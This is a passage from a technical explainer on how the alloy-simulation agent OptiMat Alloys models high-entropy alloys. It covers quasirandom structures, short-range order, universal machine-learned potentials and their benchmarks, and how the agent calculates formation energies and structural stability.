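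The tool's starting estimate of the lattice constant comes from Vegard's law, a rule from 1921 which averages the pure metals' lattice constants, weighted by their shares:

$$a_{\text{alloy}} = \sum_i x_i a_i$$

FCC nickel has a lattice constant of 3.524 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), and copper has one of 3.615. For an alloy of three parts nickel to one part copper, the estimated lattice constant is 0.75 × 3.524 + 0.25 × 3.615 = 3.547 ångströms.

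The pure-metal values in OptiMat Alloys come from calculations with the same universal potential, with a separate value for each structure type. For an FCC alloy containing chromium, the tool therefore uses the lattice constant of hypothetical FCC chromium, although real chromium is BCC. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, since a good guess mainly saves relaxation steps.

### What the random model leaves out

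A quasirandom structure is a good model only if the real alloy is close to random. In many alloys, some metals tend to have particular neighbours, which metallurgists call short-range order. The crystal keeps its structure type and has no long-range pattern, but its neighbour statistics differ from those of a random mixture. The quasirandom method removes short-range order because it treats any deviation from random statistics as an error.

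The Warren–Cowley parameter measures the effect. If $c_j$ is the share of metal $j$ in the alloy and $p_{ij}$ its share among the neighbours of metal $i$, then

$$\alpha_{ij} = 1 - \frac{p_{ij}}{c_j}$$

A value of zero means random, a negative value means that the two metals are neighbours more often than chance would predict, and a positive value means less often. Nitol, Tamm and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving DFT accuracy in short range ordering and stacking fault energy*, list values for CoCrFeNi at 500 kelvin from earlier DFT-based simulations. For chromium they translate into the following numbers of nearest neighbours:

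| Neighbours of a chromium atom | Random alloy | With short-range order | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 3.0 | 3.9 | −0.31 |
| Nickel | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.18 |
| Iron | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.10 |
| Chromium | 3.0 | 1.2 | +0.59 |

Nitol and colleagues print a formula with the opposite sign for pairs of the same metal, but they describe chromium atoms as repelling one another. The numbers support this description, because the neighbours add up to 12 only if it is correct.

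Hu and Turlo write that short-range order can shift elastic constants by 5–15%, citing Nitol and colleagues. Nitol and colleagues used a machine-learned potential trained specifically on cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel to compute each alloy's stiffness with both a quasirandom and an ordered structure. The ordered structures had 4,000 sites and came from a simulation at 300 kelvin that let atoms swap places.

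| Stiffness in gigapascals | CoCrFeNi, random | CoCrFeNi, ordered | Change | CoCrNi, random | CoCrNi, ordered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{11}$ (stretching along a cube edge) | 214 | 246 | +15% | 247 | 266 | +8% |
| $C_{12}$ (coupling between two cube directions) | 138 | 139 | +1% | 149 | 145 | −3% |
| $C_{44}$ (shearing) | 136 | 149 | +10% | 145 | 155 | +7% |
| Bulk modulus (compression from all sides) | 164 | 175 | +7% | 182 | 186 | +2% |

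The 5–15% range roughly fits CoCrFeNi, except for $C_{12}$, which hardly changes, and the effect in CoCrNi is smaller. Some of the potential's errors are larger than this. For example, its $C_{44}$ for random CoCrFeNi is 21% below the DFT value. The comparison is still informative because an error that affects both structures in the same way largely cancels out. But two alloys are too few to establish a range for all others, and the ordered structures may exaggerate the effect, because atoms in a real alloy barely move at 300 kelvin and can't reach the arrangement that the simulation finds by swapping them freely.

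Recent experiments confirm that this kind of order exists. *Direct Observation of Chemical Short-Range Order in CoCrNi Alloy Using Neutron Diffraction* (Bacurau, Salvador and colleagues, 2026) reports a broad, weak diffraction peak that a random alloy would not produce. The peak grew after 100 or 240 hours at 475 °C, or 24 hours at 525 °C. The paper also reports nickel-rich discs about 11 ångströms in radius and about one ångström thick. *Short-range order in the CoCrFeMnNi high-entropy alloy from cluster expansion* (Chen, Rignanese and Hautier, 2026) calculates that repulsion between chromium atoms is the main cause of order in the five-metal Cantor alloy, and that iron-rich clusters tend to form at lower temperatures. CoCrFeNi lies between these two alloys in composition, so it is unlikely to be completely random.

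OptiMat Alloys therefore can't reproduce some effects of heat treatment. An alloy that cooled quickly from a high temperature should be fairly close to the random model, but one that spent days at 500 °C may not be. The agent would model both the same way. Hu and Turlo mention short-range order as one possible reason why one of their six-metal predictions disagrees with experiment.

### Modelling the order

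Hu and Turlo plan to add a method that combines Monte Carlo with molecular dynamics. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces on the atoms and follows their motion in tiny time steps at a chosen temperature. Atoms in a solid rarely change places during such a short simulation, so the program regularly proposes a swap between two atoms of different metals. If the swap lowers the energy, the program accepts it. If it raises the energy by $\Delta E$, the standard rule accepts it with the probability

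$$P = e^{-\Delta E / kT}$$

A swap that raises the energy by 0.1 electronvolts has about a 10% chance of being accepted at 500 kelvin and a 41% chance at 1,300 kelvin, so an alloy becomes less ordered as it gets hotter. The quasirandom search also swaps atoms, but it evaluates each swap using neighbour statistics, without calculating an energy.

The method would be slow for a chat-based tool. Nitol and colleagues ran five million steps to calculate their elastic constants. OptiMat Alloys takes several minutes to relax a 500-atom crystal in 1,000 steps or fewer, so five million steps at that rate would take more than a week. Shorter runs may be enough for a rough estimate, but the result would also depend on whether the universal potential correctly predicts the small energy differences between arrangements.

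An option that takes less computation is to aim for partial order from the start. According to *Models of configurationally-complex alloys made simple*, sqsgenerator can already do this using the same search, with the desired neighbour statistics as the target instead of random ones. However, someone must first measure or calculate those statistics, which are usually unknown for a new alloy.

*A structural modeling approach to solid solutions* (2018) introduced an alternative to quasirandom structures, the "similar atomic environment" method, which compares the surroundings of the atoms in a cell with those in an ideal random alloy. For equal mixtures of two and three metals, the method also found arrangements with no mismatch in cells of 54 or 108 atoms. *ProME* (2025) extends the method to short-range order and reports that its running time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, while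 that of ATAT's quasirandom search grows roughly with the square. Kądzielawa's *On generating Special Quasirandom Structures* (2026) keeps quasirandom structures but searches for them by evolving a population of cells over many generations, removing the worst and producing new cells from the rest.

Cluster expansion, the method Chen and colleagues used, fits a simple energy formula for pairs and larger groups of atoms to a set of DFT results. The formula is fast enough to test huge numbers of arrangements at any temperature, so it can predict order instead of assuming there is none. But the method requires a new fit for every set of metals, which makes it a poor match for an agent meant to answer questions about almost any alloy.

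The coherent potential approximation doesn't use a supercell. It surrounds each atom with an averaged medium representing the random mixture, so the composition doesn't need rounding. Its standard form can't represent short-range order or the small shifts of atoms away from their ideal sites. For CoCrFeNi, Hu and Turlo note that published elastic constants from this method are systematically higher than those from DFT calculations with quasirandom supercells.

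## How machine-learned potentials replace quantum calculations

Once the atoms are on their sites, OptiMat Alloys must calculate the crystal's energy and the force on every atom hundreds of times during relaxation. DFT would take days or weeks to do this on a desktop computer, so the agent uses a universal potential's neural network instead.

### From positions to forces

The network receives the element and position of each atom, along with the size and shape of the supercell. It gets no information about electrons. The calculation has four steps:

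1. The network assigns each atom a list of numbers that depends only on its element, so all iron atoms start out the same.
2. It links each atom to every neighbour within a cutoff distance, which is 6 ångströms in ORB v3, the agent's default potential. In FCC CoCrFeNi, this gives each atom 78 neighbours.
3. It updates each atom's numbers using the numbers of its neighbours, their distances and their directions. After a few rounds, an iron atom among chromium atoms has different numbers from one among nickel atoms.
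4. It converts each atom's numbers into an energy and adds up the energies of all the atoms.

If $h_i$ is the list of numbers for atom $i$ and $\mathbf{r}_{ij}$ is the vector from atom $i$ to its neighbour $j$, one round of updates and the final sum are

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = U\Bigl(h_i^{(t)},\ \sum_j M\bigl(h_i^{(t)}, h_j^{(t)}, \mathbf{r}_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad E = \sum_i \varepsilon\bigl(h_i^{(T)}\bigr)$$

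Training determines the functions $M$, $U$ and $\varepsilon$, and $T$ is the number of rounds. The force on an atom follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \mathbf{r}_i}$$

If moving an atom by 0.01 ångströms (Å) lowers the energy by 0.001 electronvolts (eV), the force in that direction is 0.1 eV/Å. The software computes the forces on all atoms in a single backward pass through the network. Each atom's energy contribution depends only on its surroundings, so the computing time grows at most in proportion to the number of atoms, while the time for conventional DFT grows with the cube of that number.

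Some networks skip the derivative and predict the forces with a separate output. This saves time and memory, but the forces may then not match the energy. The mismatch especially affects calculations of atomic vibrations, which depend on small changes in the forces. Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard for these potentials, includes a test of heat conduction by vibrations, with errors on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. ORB v2, which predicts forces directly, has an error of 1.73. ORB v3 comes in both forms, and the one that derives forces from the energy has an error of 0.21. The two versions also differ in their training data, but eqV2 M, which also predicts forces directly, has an error of 1.77 even though it is among the better models at judging stability. Hu and Turlo used the energy-based form of ORB v3, which they call "conservative", for their calculations on CoCrFeNi.

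### What the potentials learn from

During training, the network predicts the energy and forces for an arrangement of atoms that someone has already computed with DFT. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the error, which in simplified form is

$$L = w_E\,(E - E_{\text{DFT}})^2 + w_F \sum_i \bigl|\mathbf{F}_i - \mathbf{F}_{i,\text{DFT}}\bigr|^2$$

where $w_E$ and $w_F$ set the relative weight of energies and forces. A DFT calculation for 100 atoms provides one energy but 300 force components, so most of the information is in the forces.

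The potentials in OptiMat Alloys draw on three main datasets:

- MPtrj contains 1.58 million snapshots from relaxations in the Materials Project, covering about 146,000 materials.
- sAlex is a selection of roughly 10 million configurations from Alexandria, a database whose developers used machine learning to search for stable compounds.
- OMat24, from Meta, has more than 100 million configurations. Meta started from Alexandria structures and displaced the atoms at random, heated the crystals in simulations or relaxed them from distorted positions.

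The distorted crystals in OMat24 help train a potential to predict how quickly the energy rises when atoms move from their resting positions. Stiffness and vibrations both depend on this. The names of the potentials often indicate their training data, with "OMAT" standing for OMat24 alone and "OAM" for all three datasets.

High-entropy alloys are rare in the training data. *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (Du, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that most training structures contain three or four elements and that far fewer contain five or more. A potential is therefore trained on many smaller combinations of cobalt, chromium, iron and nickel, but on few crystals that mix five or six metals, so it must extrapolate from simpler cases to predict how those alloys behave.

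### ORB, MACE and NequIP

OptiMat Alloys offers eight potentials from three families. Hu and Turlo tested one main model from each.

| | ORB v3 | MACE omat-0 | NequIP-OAM-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use in the agent | Default | Vibrations | Highest accuracy |
| Behaviour under rotation | Learned from data | Built in | Built in |
| Elements covered by the family | 117 | 89 | 86 |
| Adjustable parameters | 25.5 million | About 9 million | 32.1 million |
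| Largest tested CoCrFeNi crystal that fit in 16 GB | 2,916 atoms | 4,000 atoms | 500 atoms |

The figure of 9 million parameters comes from MACE-MPA-0, which has the same architecture as MACE omat-0 but different training data.

If a crystal rotates, its energy must stay the same and the forces on its atoms must rotate with it. MACE and NequIP are "equivariant", meaning they guarantee this mathematically. ORB uses a simpler network that learns the rule approximately from examples. NequIP processes each atom's neighbours one at a time, so it needs several rounds to capture angles and more complicated shapes. MACE needs fewer rounds because it combines several neighbours in a single message.

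ORB's longer list of elements probably matters little in practice. ORB v3 and MACE omat-0 share most of their training data, so the extra elements are more likely ones the network accepts as input than ones it has learned well. All three families cover the metals in ordinary alloys.

Memory matters more to users. On Hu and Turlo's 16 GB graphics card, NequIP-OAM-XL ran out of memory at 1,372 atoms, so it can handle the agent's default crystals of 500 atoms but not the large setting of 2,048. It also needs a separate software environment, and exchanging data with that environment considerably slows the relaxation of larger crystals. ORB v3 ran with 4,000 atoms when it predicted forces directly, but not in its conservative form, because the backward pass has to keep intermediate results in memory.

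### Checking the million-fold speedup

Hu and Turlo timed the potentials and VASP, a widely used DFT program, on FCC CoCrFeNi using the same graphics card. Each time below is for one calculation of the energy and forces with the atoms held in place. The ORB column gives times for the form that predicts forces directly.

| Atoms | DFT | ORB v3 | Stated speedup | Basis of the DFT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
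| 32 | 11.6 minutes | 0.10 seconds | 7,000 | 60 steps, not converged |
| 108 | 79.5 minutes | 0.10 seconds | 48,000 | 60 steps, not converged |
| 256 | 3.78 days | 0.10 seconds | 3.3 million | One 90.7-minute step, multiplied by 60 |
| 500 | Not run | 0.11 seconds | – | – |
| 4,000 | Not run | 0.20 seconds | – | – |

The preprint gives the potentials' times in milliseconds, but the unit must be seconds. For 32 atoms, 11.6 minutes is 696 seconds, and dividing this by 0.10 seconds gives the stated speedup of 7,000. With 0.10 milliseconds, the speedup would be 7 million. The other two stated speedups also match the times only if the unit is seconds.

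The preprint's reported time for the agent's stiffness calculation supports this reading. The calculation requires up to 18,000 evaluations, which for 500 atoms would take about 33 minutes at 0.11 seconds each, close to the 20 to 30 minutes Hu and Turlo report. At 0.11 milliseconds each, it would take about two seconds.

DFT improves its estimate of the electron density step by step until the energy stops changing, but the runs with 32 and 108 atoms had not reached that point after 60 steps. Finishing them would have taken longer, so the true speedup on this card is higher than the stated one. Hu and Turlo correctly call the DFT times lower bounds, but they call the speedups upper bounds, when these should be lower bounds too.

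The 3.78 days for 256 atoms is an extrapolation from the single step that the program completed, whose duration Hu and Turlo multiplied by 60. That step took 68 times as long as an average step with 108 atoms, probably because the calculation no longer fit in the card's 16 GB of memory. If the time grew with the cube of the number of atoms, the step would take only 13 times as long, 60 steps would take about 18 hours, and the speedup would be around 600,000.

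The measurements therefore support a speedup of several thousand times for about 30 atoms and several tens of thousands for about 100 on this card. The million-fold figure in the preprint is based on one extrapolated run on unsuitable hardware. Researchers usually run DFT for larger crystals on many processors, which shortens the wait. In a DFT relaxation, the calculation at each new set of atomic positions can also start from the previous electron density, so later calculations need fewer steps than the first.

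The potentials' times barely increase with size, because a small crystal leaves most of a graphics card idle and fixed overhead accounts for much of the 0.1 seconds. The times must eventually rise as crystals get larger, and the conservative form of ORB v3 already goes from 0.12 seconds at 1,372 atoms to 0.18 seconds at 2,916.

Users will notice a much smaller speedup than the table suggests, because a single evaluation is only a small part of a request. Building and relaxing a 500-atom crystal takes 3 to 7 minutes, enough time for 1,600 to 3,800 evaluations on the graphics card. This includes the search for a quasirandom arrangement, followed by a relaxation that may use up to 1,000 steps, half of them on the slower main processor. Hu and Turlo estimate that their alloy studies would have taken a few weeks on a supercomputer with DFT, compared with hours per composition on a workstation.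 They did not run that comparison, but it reflects what a researcher would gain better than the time for a single evaluation does.

### Accuracy in Hu and Turlo's tests

A fast potential is useful only if its results are close to those of DFT, and ideally to measurements. Hu and Turlo compared the potentials' results with both. The ranges below run from the best to the worst of the three main potentials.

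| Test set | Compared with | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements, about 180 data points | DFT values from the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) | Lattice constant | Average error 0.09–0.12 Å |
| Elements | OQMD | Most stable structure | Correct in 79–89% of cases |
| 28 alloys of two or more metals | Hu and Turlo's own DFT | Lattice constant | Average error up to 0.011 Å |
| 28 alloys | Hu and Turlo's own DFT | Formation energy | Average error up to 14 meV/atom |
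| 20 pure metals | Measurements | Bulk modulus | Average error 16–25 GPa |
| 20 pure metals | Measurements | Thermal expansion | Average error 2.8–6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per kelvin |
| 20 pure metals | Measurements | Heat capacity | Average error 0.8–1.0 J/(mol·K) |

"Up to" refers to the average error of the worst potential, so the error for an individual alloy can be larger. The predicted lattice constants of alloys are still very accurate. An error of 0.011 ångströms is 0.3% of the lattice constant of CoCrFeNi. The error for elements is about ten times larger, perhaps because that test includes elements in structures they don't normally form. MACE, for example, performs poorly on elements in the diamond structure.

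The potentials are less accurate for some other properties. An error of 16 to 25 gigapascals in bulk modulus would be 9–14% of nickel's value, which is about 180 gigapascals. The average error in thermal expansion is between a sixth and two fifths of copper's value, which is about 16.5 × 10⁻⁶ per kelvin. Heat capacity is much easier to predict, because most metals have nearly the same value per atom at room temperature, about 25 J/(mol·K).

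The result for stable structures matters when a user asks the agent whether an alloy is more stable as FCC or BCC. A potential that predicts the wrong structure for one pure element in five to ten will also make mistakes with alloys, particularly when two structures have almost the same energy.

### Tests by other researchers

The 28 alloys are a small sample, and Hu and Turlo chose them. Hart and Pursley (2026) ran a much larger test in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, comparing fourteen potentials with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of the developers had used for training. The test covered 1.45 million structures, nearly all of them intermetallics, compounds whose metals are arranged in a regular pattern.

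DFT databases do not agree perfectly, because their operators choose different numerical settings. Hart and Pursley found a typical difference of 6–8 meV/atom between databases for the same crystal, though a few very large differences raise the average to 16–30 meV/atom. The average error was 32.7 meV/atom for the version of MACE trained on OMat24 and 35.8 for ORB v3, so both are a little less accurate than a second DFT database would be. The most accurate of the fourteen models, which did not include NequIP-OAM-XL, was eqV2, with an average error of 18.3 meV/atom.

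Nearly half of ORB v3's error came from relaxation. The error fell to 20.2 when Hart and Pursley kept the atoms in their AFLOW positions. OptiMat Alloys relaxes every crystal with the potential, so the higher error, which includes relaxation, is the relevant one for its users.

Both figures exceed Hu and Turlo's 14 meV/atom, but the results are compatible. In the AFLOW set, 71% of the structures have a positive formation energy, many of them far from anything that would form in practice, and the errors grow with distance from stability. For structures close to stable, both potentials are typically off by only about 5 to 6 meV/atom. Hart and Pursley also checked whether the potentials had merely memorised their training data. For models trained on OMat24, the average error was 5 to 12 meV/atom higher for structures missing from the training data, a noticeable but not drastic increase.

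Hart and Pursley warn that formation energies can be wrong when a potential gives faulty energies for the pure elements. MACE-MPA-0 assigned iron in a collapsed diamond-like structure an energy 0.94 eV/atom below that of normal iron. If a program used this structure as the reference for pure iron, the formation energy of CoCrFeNi, which is one quarter iron, would be wrong by 0.235 eV/atom, even if the potential described the alloy perfectly. Hart and Pursley found ten faulty element references in five of the fourteen models. MACE omat-0 does not have the fault with iron, but anyone who adds a new potential to the agent should check the pure elements first.

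Ordered compounds are also easier to model than the random mixtures that OptiMat Alloys simulates. Du and colleagues tested eleven potentials on 7,599 structures with at least five elements mixed together and found average formation-energy errors of 41 to 67 meV/atom. Only 1,867 of these structures were metals or intermetallics. The rest contained elements such as oxygen, sulphur or chlorine, so the range does not apply directly to alloys. Their force results are more relevant to alloys, because mixing large and small atoms always squeezes some neighbours together. Force errors were 1.8 to 1.95 times as large when two atoms were closer together than usual as when they were farther apart by the same amount.

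*Fine-tuning of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials for high-entropy alloys* (2026) reports large scatter in the mixing energies that five common potentials predict for a sulphide containing up to five metals. Alloys pose a similar difficulty, although this material is not an alloy either. The mixing energy is a small difference between large total energies, so a potential can predict the totals well and still get the mixing energy wrong.

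*Machine learning potentials for modeling alloys across compositions* (Sheriff, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most negative assessment of universal potentials on real alloys. It reports errors of up to 4,500 meV/atom for MatterSim, another universal potential, on random mixtures of chromium, cobalt and nickel, and similar average errors for MACE and ORB. Errors this large are hard to believe, because the entire energy that holds an atom in solid chromium, cobalt or nickel is between 4,000 and 4,500 meV. A potential with such an error would barely distinguish the metal from a gas. More likely, the DFT program and the potentials measured energy from different zero points. Formation energies avoid this problem if the same potential computes the energies of both the alloy and the pure metals, as it does in OptiMat Alloys.

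Sheriff and colleagues' broader argument is still sound. The energy differences that come with short-range order are around 10 meV/atom, smaller than the average errors of most universal potentials. These errors partly cancel when the composition stays the same, but they may not cancel completely. A potential trained for one set of metals can be more accurate, and Sheriff and colleagues' potential predicted the melting point of CoCrNi to within 3% of the measured value. But like a cluster expansion, such a potential must be refitted for each set of metals.

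### Stiffness, vibrations and the leaderboard

A crystal's stiffness depends on how its energy curves as it deforms, not just on the energy itself. Older universal potentials underestimated stiffness. Hart and Pursley found that CHGNet, from 2023, predicted shear moduli at about half the DFT value. In the same test, ORB v3 and MACE-MPA-0 were within 3% of DFT on average, after Hart and Pursley removed structures for which AFLOW used a different form of DFT.

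The ranking of potentials depends on the test. In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories* (2025), a conservative version of ORB v3 had the lowest error in bulk modulus across 12,122 materials, and mace-mh-1, the model the paper introduces, had the lowest error in shear modulus. Du and colleagues ranked NequIP-OAM-XL first for elastic properties on 480 of their many-element structures. A low average error does not guarantee an accurate value for a particular alloy. For example, ORB v3 gives clearly lower stiffness for CoCrFeNi than the other two potentials in OptiMat Alloys do.

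Vibrations depend on the same curvature. *ILMlip* (2026), which introduces a series of potentials from very small to very large, reports that small models lose accuracy mainly where this curvature matters. Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* uses heat conduction to test how well potentials capture it, and gives the worst score, 2, when a potential fails to produce a valid result.

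Half of the overall Matbench Discovery score depends on how well a potential recognises stable crystals, 40% on heat conduction and 10% on the positions of the atoms after relaxation (*DPA4*, 2026). A crystal counts as stable if no other compound or mixture of compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Recognition of stable crystals is measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a potential finds most of the stable crystals and mislabels few unstable ones as stable. The leaderboard showed 49 models in late November 2026.

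| Place | Model | Overall score | F1 for stability | Average energy error (meV/atom) | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.913 | 0.935 | 17 | 0.081 |
| 13 | NequIP-OAM-XL | 0.886 | 0.906 | 20 | 0.125 |
| 19 | ORB v3 | 0.861 | 0.905 | 24 | 0.210 |
| 25 | MACE-MPA-0 | 0.795 | 0.852 | 28 | 0.412 |

MACE omat-0 is not on the list. The most similar model there is MACE-MPA-0, but it was not trained on OMat24, so its score is only a rough guide to how MACE omat-0 would perform.

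The potentials in OptiMat Alloys have fallen behind the best available, but not far. NequIP-OAM-XL and ORB v3 are almost equal at recognising stable crystals, and both are about 0.03 below the leader. About half of ORB v3's gap to first place comes from heat conduction, so a newer potential would probably improve heat-dependent properties more than formation energies. Leaderboard rankings also change quickly. PET-OAM-XL was first in February 2026, according to NCCR MARVEL's *A new reference model for machine-learning–driven materials discovery* (2026), but had dropped to eighth by November.

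The leaderboard has limited relevance for random alloys. As Hart and Pursley note, its developers computed the test crystals with the Materials Project's DFT settings, so it partly measures how closely a potential reproduces its training data. For someone studying high-entropy alloys, a few DFT calculations on their chosen metals are a better guide than the difference between 13th and 19th place.

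### Errors that come from DFT itself

Even a potential that reproduced DFT perfectly would repeat its errors. All the potentials in OptiMat Alloys were trained on calculations that used the same approximate energy formula, PBE, which Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof published in 1996. For gold, PBE predicts a lattice constant about 2% larger than the measured one, and a potential trained on PBE should predict much the same. For Cu₃Au, Sheriff and colleagues' specially trained potential reproduced the trends in short-range order but not the measured amounts, and they attribute the difference to known errors of the DFT formula.

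Switching potentials doesn't remove this bias, because ORB, MACE and NequIP all share it. They also share training data, and Hart and Pursley found that two models trained on the same dataset make more similar errors than two trained on different ones. In 643 of 1.4 million structures, two DFT databases agreed while the potentials agreed on a different, wrong energy, so comparing potentials would not have exposed the error. About two thirds of these structures contained heavy transition metals from the group that includes molybdenum and tungsten, which are common in high-temperature alloys.

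Magnetism is another source of error. Iron, cobalt and nickel atoms act like small magnets, and an alloy's energy depends on how they point relative to one another. The potentials take only elements and positions as input, so they predict a single energy for each arrangement of atoms, whatever its magnetic state. Their training data reflect magnetism only through the state in which each DFT calculation ended, which is sometimes wrong. Hart and Pursley identified 362 entries in Alexandria with no magnetism for which AFLOW lists a magnetic state of lower energy.

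Researchers disagree on how much magnetism affects the accuracy of these potentials. *How Can Machine Learning Accelerate CALPHAD Free Energy Modeling?* (2026) leaves iron, cobalt and nickel out of its alloys because magnetism can cause systematic errors in universal potentials, but this was a precaution and not based on a test. Matbench Discovery's *Nequip-OAM-L* (2025) breaks down the errors of a smaller NequIP model by element, and the errors for chromium, manganese and iron are about twice those for nickel or copper. However, the test set includes many compounds with oxygen and other nonmetals, which can be difficult for reasons other than magnetism. Hart and Pursley tested potentials on metals alone and found none with a larger average error for magnetic structures than for nonmagnetic ones. This is the most relevant evidence for alloys, although a random mixture such as CoCrFeNi has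 more complicated magnetism than an ordered compound.

The potentials also output no electron density, which is why electronic, optical and magnetic properties remain a matter for DFT.

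## How energy, stiffness and heat-dependent properties are calculated

OptiMat Alloys uses a universal potential to find the energy of a single arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. It calculates the properties by comparing these results for slightly different versions of the same crystal. Its code therefore lets the atoms settle first and uses the settled crystal for all other calculations.

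### Relaxation in two stages

Every atom starts on an ideal site of the crystal, where large atoms have too little room and small ones have more than they need. The code moves the atoms with an algorithm called FIRE (fast inertial relaxation engine), which treats them roughly like balls rolling downhill. They pick up speed in the direction of the forces. When they begin to move uphill in energy, the program stops them and continues with smaller steps.

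Hu and Turlo split this work between the graphics card and the main processor:

| | Coarse stage | Fine stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Graphics card | Main processor |
| Stops when every force is below | 0.01 eV/Å | 0.001 eV/Å |
| Maximum number of steps | 500 | 500 |

The graphics card is faster than the main processor but less exact, and its rounding errors add noise to the forces. In a typical metal, a leftover force of 0.001 eV/Å means that an atom is about 0.0001 Å from its resting position. Calculating an alloy's density doesn't require that precision, but calculating its stiffness and vibrations does, because they depend on very small changes in energy and force.

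The supercell also grows or shrinks during relaxation until the pressure is close to zero. The code scales all three directions by the same factor, so a cube stays a cube. Hu and Turlo chose this constraint because, if the cell could also stretch and shear, an FCC alloy that is more stable as HCP might turn into HCP, and the user couldn't compare the two structures.

The constraint matters little for FCC and BCC, because a random alloy with either structure is cubic on average. An HCP crystal has two independent lengths, the spacing $a$ of the atoms within a layer and the height $c$ of two layers. OptiMat Alloys fixes the ratio $c/a$ at $\sqrt{8/3}$, or 1.633, for every HCP alloy. This is the ratio for a stack of hard balls, but real metals deviate from it, with ratios of 1.62 for cobalt, 1.59 for titanium and 1.86 for zinc.

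The energy penalty grows with the square of the deviation. In a metal as stiff in shear as CoCrFeNi, a 1% error in the ratio adds about 0.4 meV/atom and a 3% error adds about 3.6 meV/atom. For cobalt-rich alloys, the penalty is smaller than the usual error of the potentials. However, it always makes HCP look less stable than it is and has almost no effect on FCC and BCC, so it can change which structure appears most stable when their energies are close. A mostly zinc alloy would be badly distorted.

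### Checking that the crystal kept its structure

Atoms can leave their sites even if the cell keeps its shape, so after relaxation the code determines the structure around each atom with polyhedral template matching, a method introduced in *Robust Structural Identification via Polyhedral Template Matching* (Larsen, Schmidt and Schiøtz, 2016). The method overlays an atom and its nearest neighbours on an ideal template of each structure. The FCC and HCP templates both have 12 neighbours, but the triangle of neighbours above the atom points the same way as the triangle below it in HCP and the opposite way in FCC. The BCC template has 14 neighbours, eight in the first shell and six in the second.

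To compare the two sets of points, the program centres them on each other, then rotates and scales them until they fit as closely as possible. What remains is the root-mean-square deviation

$$\text{RMSD} = \min_{s,\,Q} \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\, s\,\mathbf{v}_i - Q\,\mathbf{w}_i \bigr|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ are the actual positions, $\mathbf{w}_i$ those of the template, $s$ is the scaling factor and $Q$ the rotation. The template with the smallest deviation wins. Twelve neighbours can be paired with twelve template points in 479 million ways, too many to try for every atom. Larsen and colleagues avoid this by drawing the polyhedron that the neighbours form and trying only the pairings that match its corners and edges. Because the method uses a fixed number of neighbours and no cutoff distance, it copes well with strained crystals and vibrating atoms.

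Even a disordered cluster resembles one template more than the others, so users of the method usually set a maximum deviation. *The bcc coating of Lennard-Jones crystal nuclei vanishes* (2024) sets this limit at 0.12 and classifies anything above it as fluid-like. As the title indicates, a layer of BCC atoms that one algorithm finds on the surface of small crystals can disappear when another is used, so the percentage of matching atoms depends partly on the method.

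The agent calls a crystal structurally stable if at least 90% of its atoms match the original structure, so up to 50 atoms in a 500-atom cell may fail to match. An alloy labelled stable may still be unstable, because the cell's fixed shape blocks some of the ways a crystal could transform. For example, a BCC crystal becomes FCC if one edge of its cube grows 41% longer than the other two. An alloy that would otherwise transform this way can't do so during the check, and may pass with a perfect score. The stiffness calculation could reveal the problem, since such a crystal would lower its energy when stretched.

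### Formation energy and the temperature where entropy wins

The formation energy compares the relaxed alloy with its pure metals:

$$E_f = \frac{E_{\text{alloy}}}{N} - \sum_i x_i E_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms, $x_i$ the share of metal $i$, and $E_i$ the energy per atom of that metal in its most stable structure, computed with the same potential. The code also calculates a mixing energy, which instead uses the energy of each pure metal in the alloy's structure. The formation and mixing energies can differ in sign. In DFT, FCC chromium is roughly 400 meV/atom higher in energy than ordinary BCC chromium. CoCrFeNi is one quarter chromium, so this difference alone lowers its mixing energy by about 100 meV/atom relative to its formation energy and makes the mixing energy negative. A negative mixing energy therefore does not mean that the alloy is lower in energy than the pure metals in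 their most stable structures.

Hu and Turlo computed reference data for each potential by relaxing the elements in the five structures the agent supports. These structures do not include the stable form of manganese, which has 58 atoms in its repeating unit. If the reference for manganese comes from one of the simpler structures, formation energies of manganese alloys will be too low.

The temperature at which the entropy of mixing makes up for CoCrFeNi's formation energy of +78 meV/atom follows from Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin:

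$$T = \frac{E_f}{k \ln 4} = \frac{78}{0.0862 \times 1.386} \approx 650\ \text{K}$$

The result is sensitive to small errors. An error of 14 meV/atom moves the balance point by almost 120 kelvin. That was the average error of the worst of the three main potentials in Hu and Turlo's alloy test.

A more serious limitation is that the estimate compares the alloy only with its pure metals. An alloy can decompose if some combination of phases has a lower free energy than the uniform mixture, even if none of those phases is a pure metal. At 750 °C (1,023 K), the estimate puts the free energy of CoCrFeNi 44 meV/atom below that of the pure metals, yet *Phase separation of metastable CoCrFeNi high entropy alloy at intermediate temperatures* (2016) reports that the alloy decomposed after 800 hours at this temperature.

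The mixture stays uniform at higher temperatures. In *Effect of Long-Time Annealing at 1000 °C on Phase Constituent and Microhardness*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) kept alloys with 20% cobalt and varying amounts of chromium, iron and nickel at 1,000 °C for 30 days. Alloys with less than 30% chromium remained a single FCC phase. Those with more than 40% formed the σ phase, a compound with a complicated crystal structure, which made them harder. For CoCrFeNi, which has 25% chromium, the two experiments suggest that the uniform alloy becomes stable somewhere between 750 and 1,000 °C, well above the simple estimate of 380 °C.

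The Cantor alloy, which also contains manganese, separates into different phases too, given enough time. *Decomposition of the single-phase high-entropy alloy CrMnFeCoNi after prolonged anneals*, a paper from the Max Planck institute for iron research in Düsseldorf (MPIE), reports that a sample contained precipitates with three different compositions after 500 days at 500 °C.

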